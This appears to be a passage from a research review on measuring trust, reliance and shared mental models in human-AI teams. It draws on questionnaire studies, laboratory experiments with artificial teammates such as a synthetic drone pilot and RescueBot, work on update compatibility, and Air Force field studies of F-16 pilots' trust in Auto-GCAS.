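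People's general attitudes toward AI are also weak predictors of how much they trust or rely on a particular system. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), an experiment on people who overestimate their own competence, participants' propensity to trust AI had a correlation of 0.22 with their trust in the system they used, so the two measures shared about 5% of their variation. Propensity to trust did not correlate significantly with the measures of reliance.

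A change to a system can affect people's reported trust and their behaviour differently. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments that measure both, lists a study by Wang and Yin in which people reported more trust but their behaviour did not change. In another, by Rechkemmer and Yin, both measures rose.

McGrath and colleagues' results look much better, but they are for stated intentions rather than behavior. Their statistical model explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to follow the AI's recommendations, and the trust score was its only significant predictor. The participants had only read a description, though, and they stated their intentions right after rating their trust. Someone who has just written that she trusts a system will probably also write that she would follow it, since neither answer has consequences for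 her.

Reliance can differ from trust partly because it has other causes. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, notes that when automation is always present, how much a person relies on it depends on its accuracy, the difficulty of the task and the person's experience with it, as well as on trust. The students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) were sceptical of AI and complained of invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics. They still relied on it heavily, partly because social barriers kept them from asking human experts.

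A weak correlation between trust and reliance across people can also hide a strong one within each person. Suppose the clerk's trust score rises from 3 to 5 over a year, while the share of the agent's work that she accepts unread rises from 70% to 80%. Her colleague handles riskier invoices, and his trust rises from 5 to 7 and his acceptance from 40% to 50%. Both rely on the agent more as their trust grows, but a researcher who surveyed them only once would find that the colleague trusts the agent more and relies on it less. Researchers can separate the two patterns only by measuring the same people repeatedly, and the pattern within each person is the one that matters for a long working relationship.

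### Drawing out and comparing mental models

To measure a shared mental model, researchers usually start by analysing the team's task and choosing the concepts that matter most. They then ask each member how the concepts fit together:

- With relatedness ratings, members see every pair of concepts and rate how closely the two are related.
- With concept maps, they arrange concepts in a layout, often placing the team's actions in the order in which they should happen.
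- With card sorting, they put cards that carry the concepts into piles that belong together.

Relatedness ratings show most clearly how a similarity score works. Suppose the clerk and a human colleague each rate how related three concepts from their office are to one another, on a scale of 1 (unrelated) to 7 (closely related).

| Pair of concepts | Clerk | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign currency and large sum | 2 | 3 |
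| Foreign currency and director's approval | 6 | 2 |
| Large sum and director's approval | 7 | 7 |

She thinks that both foreign invoices and large ones need the director's approval. He thinks that only large ones do.

The simplest score is the correlation between the two columns. The clerk's average rating is 5, so her ratings differ from it by −3, +1 and +2. The colleague's average is 4, and his differ by −1, −2 and +3. Multiplying these row by row and adding gives 3 − 2 + 6 = 7. The squared differences add up to 14 for each of them, and 7 divided by 14 is 0.50. (In general, the divisor is the square root of the two sums multiplied together.)

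Another score, Euclidean distance, measures how far apart the ratings are. They differ by 1, 4 and 0 points, so the distance is the square root of 1 + 16 + 0, or about 4.1. Identical ratings would give 0, and the greatest possible distance here is about 10.4.

A program called Pathfinder first turns the ratings into a network. It drops the direct link between two concepts if stronger links connect them indirectly. In the clerk's network, it drops the link between "currency" and "large sum" because each has a stronger link to "approval". In the colleague's network, it drops the link between "currency" and "approval", rated 2, because each has a stronger link to "large sum", with ratings of 3 and 7.

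Pathfinder's similarity score, C, is the proportion of each concept's neighbours that two networks share, averaged across concepts. "Foreign currency" is linked only to "approval" in her network and only to "large sum" in his, so the networks share neither of its two neighbours. They share one of the two neighbours of "large sum" and one of the two neighbours of "approval". C is therefore the average of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which is 0.33.

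These scores can be sensitive to small changes. If the colleague had rated his first two pairs 2 and 3 instead of 3 and 2, the networks would have been identical and C would have risen from 0.33 to 1, but the correlation only from 0.50 to 0.79. Real studies use more concepts, which makes such jumps smaller. None of these scores measures accuracy, which requires comparing each person's answers with the company's rules or an expert's model.

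Card sorting is quicker but loses detail. If the clerk puts all three cards in one pile and her colleague leaves "foreign currency" by itself, they agree on one pair out of three, but the piles don't show how strongly either of them relates the cards in the other two pairs.

The number of ratings also grows quickly, from three pairs for three concepts to 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Choosing the concepts in advance also limits what researchers can find. If the agent gains a new tool in June, a list written in January won't include it, and the clerk and her colleague can score as highly similar while disagreeing completely about what the tool does. Researchers can instead ask people to describe the work in their own words and analyse the descriptions, which takes longer but can reveal things the researchers didn't anticipate.

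### Which methods predict how teams do

Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), in *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, combined 23 studies with 1,511 groups to test whether the choice of measurement method matters. They looked separately at team process (what members do together, such as coordinating, planning and backing each other up) and performance (how well the team meets its goals). The table gives the average correlation of each with the similarity of members' models, corrected for unreliable measurement, and the number of correlations behind each average.

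| How researchers drew out the models | Team process | Team performance |
|---|---|---|
| Relatedness ratings | 0.27 (6) | 0.23 (9) |
| Concept maps or card sorting | 0.17 (3) | 0.31 (6) |
| Questionnaires with rating scales | −0.05 (5) | 0.39 (6) |
| Analysis of people's own descriptions | 0.29, uncorrected (1) | 0.56 (2) |
| All methods | 0.22 (17) | 0.33 (19) |

Every method of measuring shared mental models predicted team performance, but only methods that captured how people organise their knowledge predicted team process, meaning how members work together. Pathfinder had the highest correlation with process, at 0.31, while methods that ignored organisation averaged 0.05. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus conclude that measuring what members know is enough to predict performance, but that predicting process requires measuring how their knowledge is structured. This is plausible, because two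 people may know the same facts about invoices and still expect the steps to happen in a different order.

The finer comparisons in the table are much less certain. The Pathfinder figure for process comes from three studies totaling 116 teams, and the 0.56 for people's own descriptions comes from 47 teams. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus treat the gap between 0.27 and 0.17 as a real difference between methods, but those averages come from 271 and 208 teams, and chance could easily produce a gap that size. They warn against drawing detailed conclusions from so few studies. They also left out research on accuracy, so their results cannot show whether it matters more for a team to agree or to be correct.

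The methods that predict coordination are also slow. Dechurch and Mesmer-Magnus point out that medical, military and disaster teams, for whom shared models probably matter most, have the least time to sort cards and rate pairs.

### What can stand in for an agent's mental model

A language model can draw a concept map, but the process that produces the map may not be the one that determines how the agent codes invoices. Researchers therefore need other evidence of what the agent has in place of a mental model, and each available kind of evidence is incomplete.

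Researchers can inspect an agent's stored representations. If its memory file lists the department head as the person who approves large sums, they can compare that entry with what a clerk on the team believes and with the facts. But the agent may fail to retrieve the entry when it matters, or act on something it learned in training that contradicts the file. Most of what a model learns in training is stored in its parameters, which nobody can read like a list.

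Asking the agent is quick, and researchers can give the clerk the same questions and compute similarity in the usual way. However, the agent's answers may depend on the wording, and it may describe the approval rule correctly but fail to follow it in its work. Researchers can rephrase the questions to check whether the answers are stable, but even stable answers may be only weakly related to what the agent does.

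Another method is to have the agent predict what its teammate will do and compare the predictions with what happens. This tests an ability the team needs, but the score has to be judged against a sensible baseline. Suppose the clerk accepts 85 of the agent's codings out of 100 and changes 15. An agent that predicts she will accept everything is right 85% of the time without knowing anything about her. An agent that identifies 10 of the 15 changes and wrongly expects 5 others is right 90% of the time. Only the second agent has learned which invoices worry her, although its score is just five percentage points higher.

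The agent can predict her behaviour correctly for the wrong reasons. It may have learned that she changes more codings on Fridays but not that she does so because the foreign invoices arrive then, and its predictions will fail when the delivery day changes. Predictions also cover only situations that come up, so they reveal little about how the agent expects her to behave in an emergency.

Predictions are a useful measure because both members can make them. The clerk can guess which invoices the agent will get wrong, the agent can guess which ones she will change, and researchers can score both sets of guesses against what happens. Walsh (2023), in *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making*, studied both directions and reports that AI support can infer a user's decision tendencies, abilities and preferences. Walsh also varied how correct and complete the members' models were,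 which makes it possible to test whether a model affects the team's decisions without measuring the model directly.

### Newer scales for cooperation and teaming

Some recent questionnaires ask people what it is like to work with a particular partner. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces two of them. Each has a version for human partners, so researchers can compare human and AI partners. People answer on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 6 (completely agree).

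The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 items about how the partner behaved in a single stretch of work, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." Attig and colleagues based the items on eight characteristics of a good partner, including predictability, knowing one's limits and accepting direction. The Teaming Perception Scale is meant to measure the sense of being a team that may develop as people keep working together. It has nine items, three each about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the person's own contribution.

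The scales were tested with 409 people. Ninety-four students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, with another person and with two artificial agents. Another 182 people checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, and 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner. The drivers answered only the cooperativity scale, because a route planner has too little independence to count as a teammate.

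The cooperativity scale's alpha averaged 0.93 and never fell below 0.90. In Hanabi, people rated human partners 4.1 on average, an agent that followed rules derived from human play 3.7, and an agent that had taught itself a less readable style 2.4. Players learned whether their partner was a person or an agent after the games but before they filled in the scales, so this knowledge could have affected their ratings but not how they played.

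The teaming scale is less even. Its items about the team had an average alpha of 0.91 and those about the partner 0.77, but those about the person's own contribution reached only 0.55, and as little as 0.37 in one Hanabi condition. People rated their own contribution at 4.5 to 4.7 whichever partner they had. They may simply like to think of themselves as cooperative, or the game may have given them no way to be anything else. (The figures were better with the chatbots, where people could choose how much effort to make.)

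Both scales measure how cooperation feels to the person, so a team can score highly on them even when its members are wrong about who checks the tax codes. Attig and colleagues have not yet linked the scores to objective results such as error rates. They also acknowledge that all three studies involved fairly short interactions, so the teaming scale has not been tested on the long partnerships it is meant for.

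### What happens when people answer for months

Frequent questionnaires quickly become a burden. If the clerk rates Jian and colleagues' 12 statements every working day for six months, she gives about 1,500 answers. She will probably start ticking the same box for every statement. With the full scale, a researcher may notice, because it makes little sense to rate a system 6 for both "deceptive" and "reliable" every day. McGrath and colleagues' three-item version would reduce her total to about 375 answers but make careless ones harder to spot.

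Questions also interrupt the work and may change it, which is why, according to McGrath and colleagues, researchers usually save the 12-item scale for the end of a task. Guo and Yang could ask for a rating after every trial in their short session, but office workers are unlikely to accept that routine. Someone asked every Friday whether her software is deceptive may start looking for deception, check more, and find errors she would otherwise have missed. Her trust then changes partly because a researcher asked about it. To detect this effect, researchers could question a random half of the staff every month and the rest only at the beginning and end, then compare how much the two groups rely on the agent.

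Mental model measures have a similar problem. Asking the clerk to rate how foreign currencies relate to the director's approval may prompt her to look up the rule. If she completes the same ratings every month, she may also repeat answers she remembers, which would make her model look more stable than it is.

The same answer can also change in meaning over time. In January, the clerk gives "The system is dependable" a 5 because the agent has never crashed. By June she has learned where the agent makes mistakes, and she gives the statement a 5 again because the agent is dependable on the domestic invoices she now leaves to it. Her score is the same, though she understands the agent much better. Her standards may also rise as she sees better tools, which would lower her score even if the agent hasn't changed.

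The Jian scale has a flaw of this kind. One of its twelve statements is "I am familiar with the system", and familiarity grows with use whether or not the system deserves trust. If the clerk's answer to that statement goes from 1 to 7 over a year and her other answers stay the same, her trust score rises by half a point. In a long study, that rise could look like evidence that trust grows with experience.

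Researchers can check whether people's answers to a scale's items still group together in the same way after several months. If the grouping has changed, comparing total scores is misleading. Attig and colleagues found that the expected grouping fitted people's answers about one of four chatbots poorly, though it fitted the same people's answers about the other three better. If a scale's structure can vary between chatbots in one study, it may well vary between a person's first week with an agent and their second year.

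Attig and colleagues recommend questioning people after each episode of work, because people who look back over several episodes tend to blur them into one judgment. Asking this often improves each answer but increases fatigue and interruption. A reasonable compromise is to use a few questionnaire items often and a full scale rarely, and to record behaviour in between.

Collecting behavioural records doesn't tire participants, but the meaning of these records also shifts over time. If the clerk overrode 15% of the agent's codings in January and overrides only 5% in June, the agent may have improved, or she may have learned to keep the difficult invoices for herself, or she may have stopped reading the codings. To find out which, someone has to count the errors in the invoices she accepted.

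## Laboratory experiments with artificial teammates

In a laboratory, researchers know which of an agent's answers are wrong, usually because they planted the errors themselves. They can also give two groups different agents and keep everything else the same, which is rarely possible in an office. But even in a long experiment, a team spends only a few hours together. The agents have also mostly been simple programs, and in one important series of experiments the "agent" was sometimes a person in another room.

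### Teams with one or two AI members

In *Let's Think Together!* (2022), Schelble and colleagues tested teams of three in NeoCITIES, a simulated emergency service in which they had to allocate scarce resources before time ran out. Some teams had three people, some had two people and an AI, and some had one person and two AIs.

Members of all these teams came to understand the work in much the same way. They built up their understanding step by step, and communication made this faster. In the mixed teams, sending messages about actions and stating the shared goals explicitly were especially helpful. People can probably guess much of what a human stranger is trying to do in an emergency, but they have less basis for guessing what an AI is trying to do.

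The people in mixed teams trusted their AI teammates less and felt that the team shared less understanding. Measured similarity between members' mental models was inconsistent in these teams. This similarity is also hard to compare with that in the all-human teams, because a team with two AIs has only one person. Researchers can't compare that person's answers with another person's, so they need a stand-in for the AI's model, which creates its own difficulties.

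*Who/What Is My Teammate?*, another experiment with NeoCITIES, found that people's sense of shared understanding did not predict their team's performance. The all-human teams also scored lower than the teams of humans and AI. The mixed teams may not have worked together better, though, because an AI that is good at the simulation can raise the team's score through its own work.

### A synthetic pilot

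Cooke's group studied all-human drone teams for years, then gave the pilot's job to a synthetic teammate. In each team, the navigator plans a route, the pilot flies it, and the photographer agrees on the drone's settings with the pilot and photographs the targets. They communicate only by text message.

*Exploratory Team Cognition and Resilience in Human Agent Teaming* (Lematta, 2019) describes the early results. In a 2017 experiment by McNeese and colleagues, teams flew five missions. Teams led by an experienced human pilot performed best, while inexperienced teams with a human pilot did not differ significantly from those with a synthetic pilot. But members of the teams with a synthetic pilot asked for information more and volunteered it less. The synthetic pilot did not anticipate what its teammates needed to know, and they seemed to respond by behaving the same way. In 2016, Chiou and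 Lee had similarly found that people in a simulated hospital shared fewer resources with an agent that cooperated less.

Teammates who rely on requests can miss information they don't know to ask for. If the navigator learns that a route has become dangerous, for example, the photographer won't know to ask about it. Consistent with this, Demir and colleagues found in 2017 that mixed teams that volunteered information more than they requested it understood the situation better during failures.

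Language models converse far more fluently than the synthetic pilot did, but this problem remains. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models on tasks shared with a teammate. In one task, the teammate went quiet, and the models made the right choice in only 20% of runs. In an earlier study of people on that task, 85% of 14 cooperative groups chose correctly, but that result is comparable only with a version of the test in which the teammate shares its clues.

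People's beliefs about a teammate also affect how they respond to it. In 2018, Demir and Cooke told some pairs that their pilot was synthetic and others that it was human, though it was human in both cases. The pairs who thought it was synthetic reported a lower workload, made more suggestions and liked the pilot more. This seems to conflict with the low trust that Schelble and colleagues found in mixed teams, but people can like a teammate without trusting it, and the two experiments used different tasks.

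### Ten missions with planted failures

Lematta's own analysis uses a longer experiment, in which 44 students formed 22 pairs. Each pair flew ten 40-minute missions with a pilot they believed was synthetic. A trained researcher played the pilot from another room and imitated the synthetic agent's limitations. The pairs flew four missions in the first session and six in the second, one to two weeks later.

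The experimenters planted no failures in the first mission, two in each of the following missions, and three in the last. Some were display failures, which the team could work around if a member who still had the readings passed them on. In others, the pilot misunderstood where to go or flew on before the photographer had taken her picture. The team then had to keep repeating the information or tell the pilot to turn back. During the last 20 minutes of the tenth mission, a simulated cyberattack made the pilot fly towards enemy territory, and the team needed to contact an intelligence officer.

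The researchers sorted the teams by performance. Lematta compared 19 of them and counted exploratory messages, meaning those that were new to the team in content, sender or recipient. The count excluded routine exchanges about targets.

| Average per mission | Low performers (7 teams) | Middle performers (7 teams) | High performers (5 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score, out of 1,000 | 275 | 303 | 381 |
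| Failures overcome | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Exploratory messages | 36 | 22 | 46 |

The groups differ in score and in failures overcome partly because the researchers used performance to form them. The middle teams processed individual targets about as efficiently as the best teams, but their overall mission scores were close to those of the worst. Lematta suggests that they kept up with the immediate problem at the expense of the mission.

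Lematta predicted that the best teams would explore most. They sent about twice as many exploratory messages as the middle teams, but the low performers came in between, so trying new things isn't enough to make a team perform well. A struggling team may send many new messages because nothing it has tried is working. The evidence is also weak. If the groups did not differ, chance would produce differences this large about 5% of the time, and Lematta set a more lenient threshold than usual (10%) because there were few teams.

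The average number of exploratory messages fell from 43 in the first mission to 26 in the eighth, then rose to 45 in the tenth. By the end of the fourth mission, the teams had met all six kinds of display and pilot failure, so they could reuse old solutions for most of the second session. The cyberattack was new, and the teams started to improvise again after six hours of flying. This is encouraging, but a drone heading for enemy territory is hard to overlook. If the pilot had instead misunderstood slightly more in every mission, the teams might never have had an obvious reason to change their routine.

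A 2019 analysis by McNeese and colleagues found more trust in high-performing mixed teams than in the others. Trust may have helped these teams coordinate, or they may have trusted the pilot more because their missions were going well.

### Which errors people can learn

A person working with an agent has to learn when to accept its answer and when to do the job herself. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examines what makes this easier. It defines a system's "error boundary" as the line between the cases the system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Two systems with the same accuracy can have very different error boundaries, and one boundary may be much easier to learn than the other.

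In one set of experiments, online workers watched objects pass along a simulated assembly line while a program called Marvin recommended whether to label each one as defective. The workers could not judge the objects themselves. They could either accept Marvin's recommendation or press a button to get the correct answer. Accepting earned them 4 cents when Marvin was right and cost them 16 cents when it was wrong, while the button paid nothing. Accepting therefore earned money on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time, because one error canceled the earnings from four correct answers.

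Bansal and colleagues describe how one worker learned that Marvin, the artificial teammate, failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, she learned to override it on small red circles. She then accepted its answer on small blue circles and lost money several times before she learned to override those too. After another mistake on a red one, she worked out that colour was irrelevant. She made most of her wrong decisions before about the 45th object and very few afterwards.

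Other workers also improved with practice. They earned more when Marvin failed on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it failed on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally earned less when the objects had more features, because each error then had more possible explanations.

Workers had the most trouble when Marvin's errors were irregular. In two versions, Marvin was always right outside the problem region but failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. Workers found this harder than when Marvin failed on every object in the region, but they still improved over time. In another version, Marvin failed on 85% of objects inside the region and 15% of those outside it, and the share of workers who made the best choice stayed near 50%.

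The payments may explain part of that result. When Marvin never fails outside the problem region, accepting its answers there earns 4 cents each time. When it fails on 15% of those objects, accepting earns only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), and a single error loses the expected gain from 16 objects. In that case, even someone who understood the pattern perfectly had little reason to act on it, so the result doesn't prove that people can't learn such patterns.

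The clerk with the invoice agent has a problem of this type. Her agent gets some domestic invoices wrong as well as many foreign ones, so any rule she uses to predict its errors will miss some. Unlike her, the online workers found out after every object whether they had chosen well, and they could press a button to get a guaranteed correct answer. Bansal and colleagues also hired 25 workers for each version and then discarded the worst-performing quarter to remove careless participants, which probably makes people in general look like better learners than they are.

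*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) says that few studies have compared different patterns of AI error. The kind of error an aid tends to make, missed dangers or false alarms, matters as well as how regular the errors are. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) used a simulated task in which people had an imperfect warning aid to help them keep drones from colliding. Missed dangers and false alarms reduced trust by similar amounts when they were equally noticeable. But people obeyed warnings more often when the aid tended to miss dangers than when it tended to give false alarms, and they were less willing to treat the miss-prone aid's silence as a sign of safety.

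### Telling people what to expect

It may be quicker to tell people how an agent fails than to let them find out. Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, tested this with a simulated disaster-relief job. Each participant decided where to place food and a generator in a city after a storm. One AI agent suggested where to put the food, and another suggested where to put the generator. Each agent also condensed information about flooding and no-go areas into a single map for the participant. Participants could accept or override the suggestions.

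Each agent was right in half of the 12 tasks. For some participants, the two agents processed the shared information in the same way and produced identical maps, while for others the agents' maps could conflict. Narayanan and Feigh told half the participants about the inconsistency and how it affected the maps, and left the rest to work this out themselves.

People with this accurate description made better decisions as the tasks went on, without working more slowly, and reported less effort and mental demand. They accepted more of the agents' suggestions without becoming biased towards them. When the agents disagreed, these people were also better at judging which was more competent. People with no description were more vigilant.

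For the clerk, then, a note such as "weak on foreign currencies" might replace weeks of trial and error. But somebody has to test the agent before writing the note, and the note has to stay accurate. Narayanan and Feigh could describe their agents' behaviour correctly because they had designed it. If the clerk's agent changes and the note doesn't, the clerk may miss errors by checking less carefully.

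### When an update moves the errors

An update can make an agent more accurate and its team less accurate. Bansal and colleagues examined this in a second paper from 2019, *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. They measure an update's compatibility, which is the share of cases the old system got right that the new one also gets right:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

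In an idealised example, a clerk works with an agent that codes 80 out of 100 invoices correctly. She has learned exactly which 20 it gets wrong, so she checks and corrects those and accepts the other 80 unread, and the team gets all 100 right. An update then raises the agent's accuracy to 90%, with a compatibility of 0.90, and the clerk keeps working as before.

| Number of invoices | Old agent | New agent | What the clerk does | Team's result after the update |
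|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | Right | Right | Accepts | Right |
| 8 | Right | Wrong | Accepts | Wrong |
| 18 | Wrong | Right | Checks | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Checks | Right |

The new agent keeps 72 (90%) of the 80 correct answers and gets the other eight wrong. It also fixes 18 of the 20 old errors, which brings it to 90 correct. But the clerk was already correcting those 18, so the team gains nothing. The eight new errors are on invoices she doesn't read, so the team's accuracy drops from 100% to 92%.

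As long as she keeps her old habits, the team's accuracy is 1 − 0.80 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.92. This depends only on the old agent's accuracy and the compatibility, not on the new agent's overall accuracy.

A compatibility of 0.90 isn't unusually low for such an update. If the new agent's errors are unrelated to the old agent's, it will get about 90% of the invoices that the old agent got right, the same as for invoices overall. For compatibility to be higher than that, the new agent has to be more accurate on the invoices that the old agent got right than on the rest.

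The clerk's checks will also mislead her. She used to find 20 errors in the 20 invoices she checked, and now she finds two. From what she can see, the agent has improved enormously, so she may decide to check even less. She would have to read some of the invoices she normally accepts to discover the new errors.

The example assumes that she knew the old errors perfectly. If she had been catching only half of them, the team would have gone from 90% to about 91%, because the new agent would have avoided most of the errors she was missing. The update hurts the team here only if she had been catching more than about 56% of the old errors. An update can therefore do the most harm to people who have learned the most about the agent, while someone who accepts everything improves from 80% to 90%.

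The damage is also temporary if the clerk learns the new pattern. She could then return to 100% by checking 10 invoices instead of 20. How long this takes depends on how easy the new errors are to learn and how soon she hears about them. If the next update arrives before she has learned the pattern, she has to start again.

Bansal and colleagues report that updating a system to make it more accurate could reduce a team's performance if the update introduced errors on cases where people had learned to trust the system. They recommend that developers penalise such errors during training, and they accept that this may sometimes be worth a small loss of accuracy.

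An office could estimate compatibility by running both versions of its agent on the same old invoices, provided it knows the right answers. But if the agent is built on a language model, the same version can answer differently on two runs. If it has a 90% chance of getting each invoice right on each run, independent of other runs, its compatibility with itself is only 0.90. The office therefore needs to run the old version twice to tell how much of the inconsistency comes from the update.

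### Trust after a failure

Experiments on trust repair usually make an agent fail once and then measure how much trust returns. Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, did this with 80 people in a simulated search and rescue task. Each participant had ten minutes to clear obstacles and carry victims to safety with a virtual agent called RescueBot. Participants worked in one of four arrangements:

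- both could do everything alone;
- the agent cleared obstacles and the person carried victims;
- they could work alone or together, but working together was four times as fast;
- they had to do everything together.

RescueBot also gave advice about rain. Its first warning was correct. The second time, it predicted light rain and advised the participant to carry on, but the rain was heavy, and anyone caught outside lost ten points (a perfect rescue was worth 36). RescueBot then admitted the mistake, explained it and apologised. Its third piece of advice was correct. Participants rated their trust on a five-point scale after each of these events.

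Trust returned to its original level in the two arrangements without joint work, but not in the two that allowed or required it. The arrangement had a small effect on how trust changed over time, accounting for about 4% of the variation in people's ratings.

The incomplete recovery need not mean that trust repair failed, because RescueBot had given one correct warning out of one by the first rating and two out of three by the last. Somebody who followed this evidence should have finished with less trust. The Beta model described earlier also predicts this. With equal weights, trust falls from 0.67 after the first warning to 0.50 after the error and rises to only 0.60 after the third warning. Trust also tracked RescueBot's trustworthiness more closely in the arrangements with joint work, which Verhagen and colleagues take as a sign of better calibration.

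It isn't obvious why joint work should have this effect, since the mistake was about the weather, not carrying victims or moving boulders. Perhaps people who needed RescueBot more paid closer attention to everything it did. The experiment also can't show how much the apology helped, because every participant received one.

An agent can also lose trust without making an error. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) had 82 people carry out a virtual military mission with a robot. The participants learned the robot's planned route in advance, but the robot then departed from it. It explained what it was doing and why to only some of the participants. The change of route led to a better result than the original plan in some cases and a worse one in others.

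People trusted the robot less after it left the path without explaining why. When it explained, their trust stayed stable and they did not report a higher workload. Kox and colleagues call this a buffering effect. Explanations seem useful for long assignments, in which an agent will often have good reasons to change a plan.

But the result of the detour affected trust by about the same amount with or without an explanation, so the explanation supported trust about as much when the detour turned out badly as when it turned out well. If an agent can always give reasonable explanations for its choices, it may keep people's trust through a series of bad ones. An experiment with a single mission can't show whether people eventually begin to discount the agent's explanations.

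### What a few hours can show about months

Short experiments are good at finding causes. When people receive different agents at random and then behave differently, the agents are probably responsible. If an office notices its staff checking less after an update, it can't be as sure that the update was the cause, because the workload may have changed in the same week.

Some of these results carry over to longer periods better than others. If people can learn an error pattern within an hour, a clerk with several months can probably learn it too, as long as she finds out about the errors. But she may also learn patterns that people in an hour-long experiment don't. Similarly, RescueBot failed to regain trust in a few minutes, but it might do so after a month of good advice.

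Experiments also contain far more failures than most jobs. In the ten drone missions, the researchers planted 19 failures in 400 minutes, or about one every 21 minutes, which gave teams good reason to stay alert. When an agent fails seriously once a month, its colleagues have weeks to relax, forget the remedy and stop checking for failures. Rare failures may not appear in an experiment unless somebody plants them. An agent that makes a certain mistake once in 500 tasks has an 82% chance of not making it in a session of 100 tasks.

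The agents were also unusually stable. Marvin kept the same error boundary throughout a game, and RescueBot followed fixed rules. When researchers do change an agent, they normally do it suddenly so that they can compare behaviour before and after. This is a reasonable way to study an update, but it reveals little about drift. The experiments are also too short for participants to lose a skill through lack of practice, or to be replaced by a colleague who has never seen the agent fail.

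Reviews of the research have a similar gap. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) finds that earlier reviews often looked at single phases or aspects of teamwork and did not treat it as a process that develops.

Researchers could close part of this gap without much more laboratory time by spreading the ten drone missions over ten months. Each student would still fly for less than seven hours, but would have time to forget what the pilot could do. The researchers could also make the pilot slightly worse before each visit and record when the team noticed. Even then, the students would spend weeks away from the agent between missions, whereas the clerk works with hers every day, and that daily routine may be what makes her stop checking.

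## Field studies of pilots and other operators over months and years

From 2015 to 2018, US Air Force researchers surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots about the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. Auto-GCAS does far less than a typical software agent, but pilots flew with it for years as part of their ordinary work, with their lives at stake, under conditions that a laboratory cannot reproduce.

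### How Auto-GCAS works

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. These crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). Older systems only gave a warning, which doesn't help a pilot who has passed out. They also gave so many false alarms that pilots turned them off.

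Niedober, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the newer system works. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map, projects the aircraft's path, and compares that path with the ground. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g, and then returns control to the pilot.

The timing was hard to get right because a system that acts too early interrupts pilots who are flying low on purpose, and one that acts too late doesn't prevent the crash. To find an acceptable moment, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers concluded that pilots would accept an automatic recovery that began at most 1.5 seconds before the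 last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. At 720 km/h, an aircraft covers 300 metres in that time.

This makes the pilot's expectations compatible with the system's behaviour without any explanation between them. A pilot who knows when he would pull up himself also knows roughly when Auto-GCAS will. Two chevrons on his head-up display give him a further cue by moving towards each other as the aircraft approaches the point of recovery.

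Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that the designers of Auto-GCAS ranked their aims. The system must first do no harm, then not get in the pilot's way, and only then avoid collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it can't save anyone who has done so.

### Why pilots resisted it

Research on the system began in 1984, but the Air Force did not introduce it into the fleet until September 2014. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a presentation for air safety investigators, mentions "fierce resistance" from pilots, even though the system might save lives. One obvious reason is that it takes full control of the aircraft. A researcher told Giardina, in *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, that pilots "did not really like" this at first. They also worried that the system would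 interfere during a mission.

Professional pride was also a factor. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, encountered the idea that flying into the ground "weeds out the weak". Some decision makers still believed that good pilots don't crash and so don't need the system. Its supporters therefore promoted it as a way to improve combat performance as well as safety, partly because combat systems tend to get funding first.

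Koltai and colleagues studied 15 test pilots who had flown with Auto-GCAS. The pilots trusted it because it avoided false alarms, had worked reliably in tests and used a manoeuvre they already knew. Many began to trust it before flying with it because they thought highly of its engineers. Unlike ordinary pilots, the test pilots had typically worked with the system for two and a half years, and some knew its designers personally.

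The researchers also worried about overtrust. The designers intended Auto-GCAS to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of crashes that had happened in the past, but not all of them. A pilot who thinks it will always save him might fly more aggressively, and the chevrons could help him do so by showing how close to the ground he can go. If pilots did this, the system could work as designed and still prevent fewer deaths than expected.

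### What pilots said in the first year

The Air Force planned a four-year study of how pilots in regular service develop trust in an autonomous system and what influences that trust. Lachance (2015), in *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*, lists six bases that researchers would visit first, along with several Air National Guard bases. An online survey went out in April 2015. The researchers also wanted to pass on pilots' problems to the engineers.

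In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) report the first year's interviews. Pilots generally received the system well and, in the researchers' judgment, trusted it appropriately. They had a "healthy skepticism" towards it, and the lives it had saved gave them a reason to trust it more. Pilots also said that activations did not damage reputation, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers were also surprised that the cue warning of an activation could change how pilots flew on operations, a side effect that the earlier work on test pilots had warned about.

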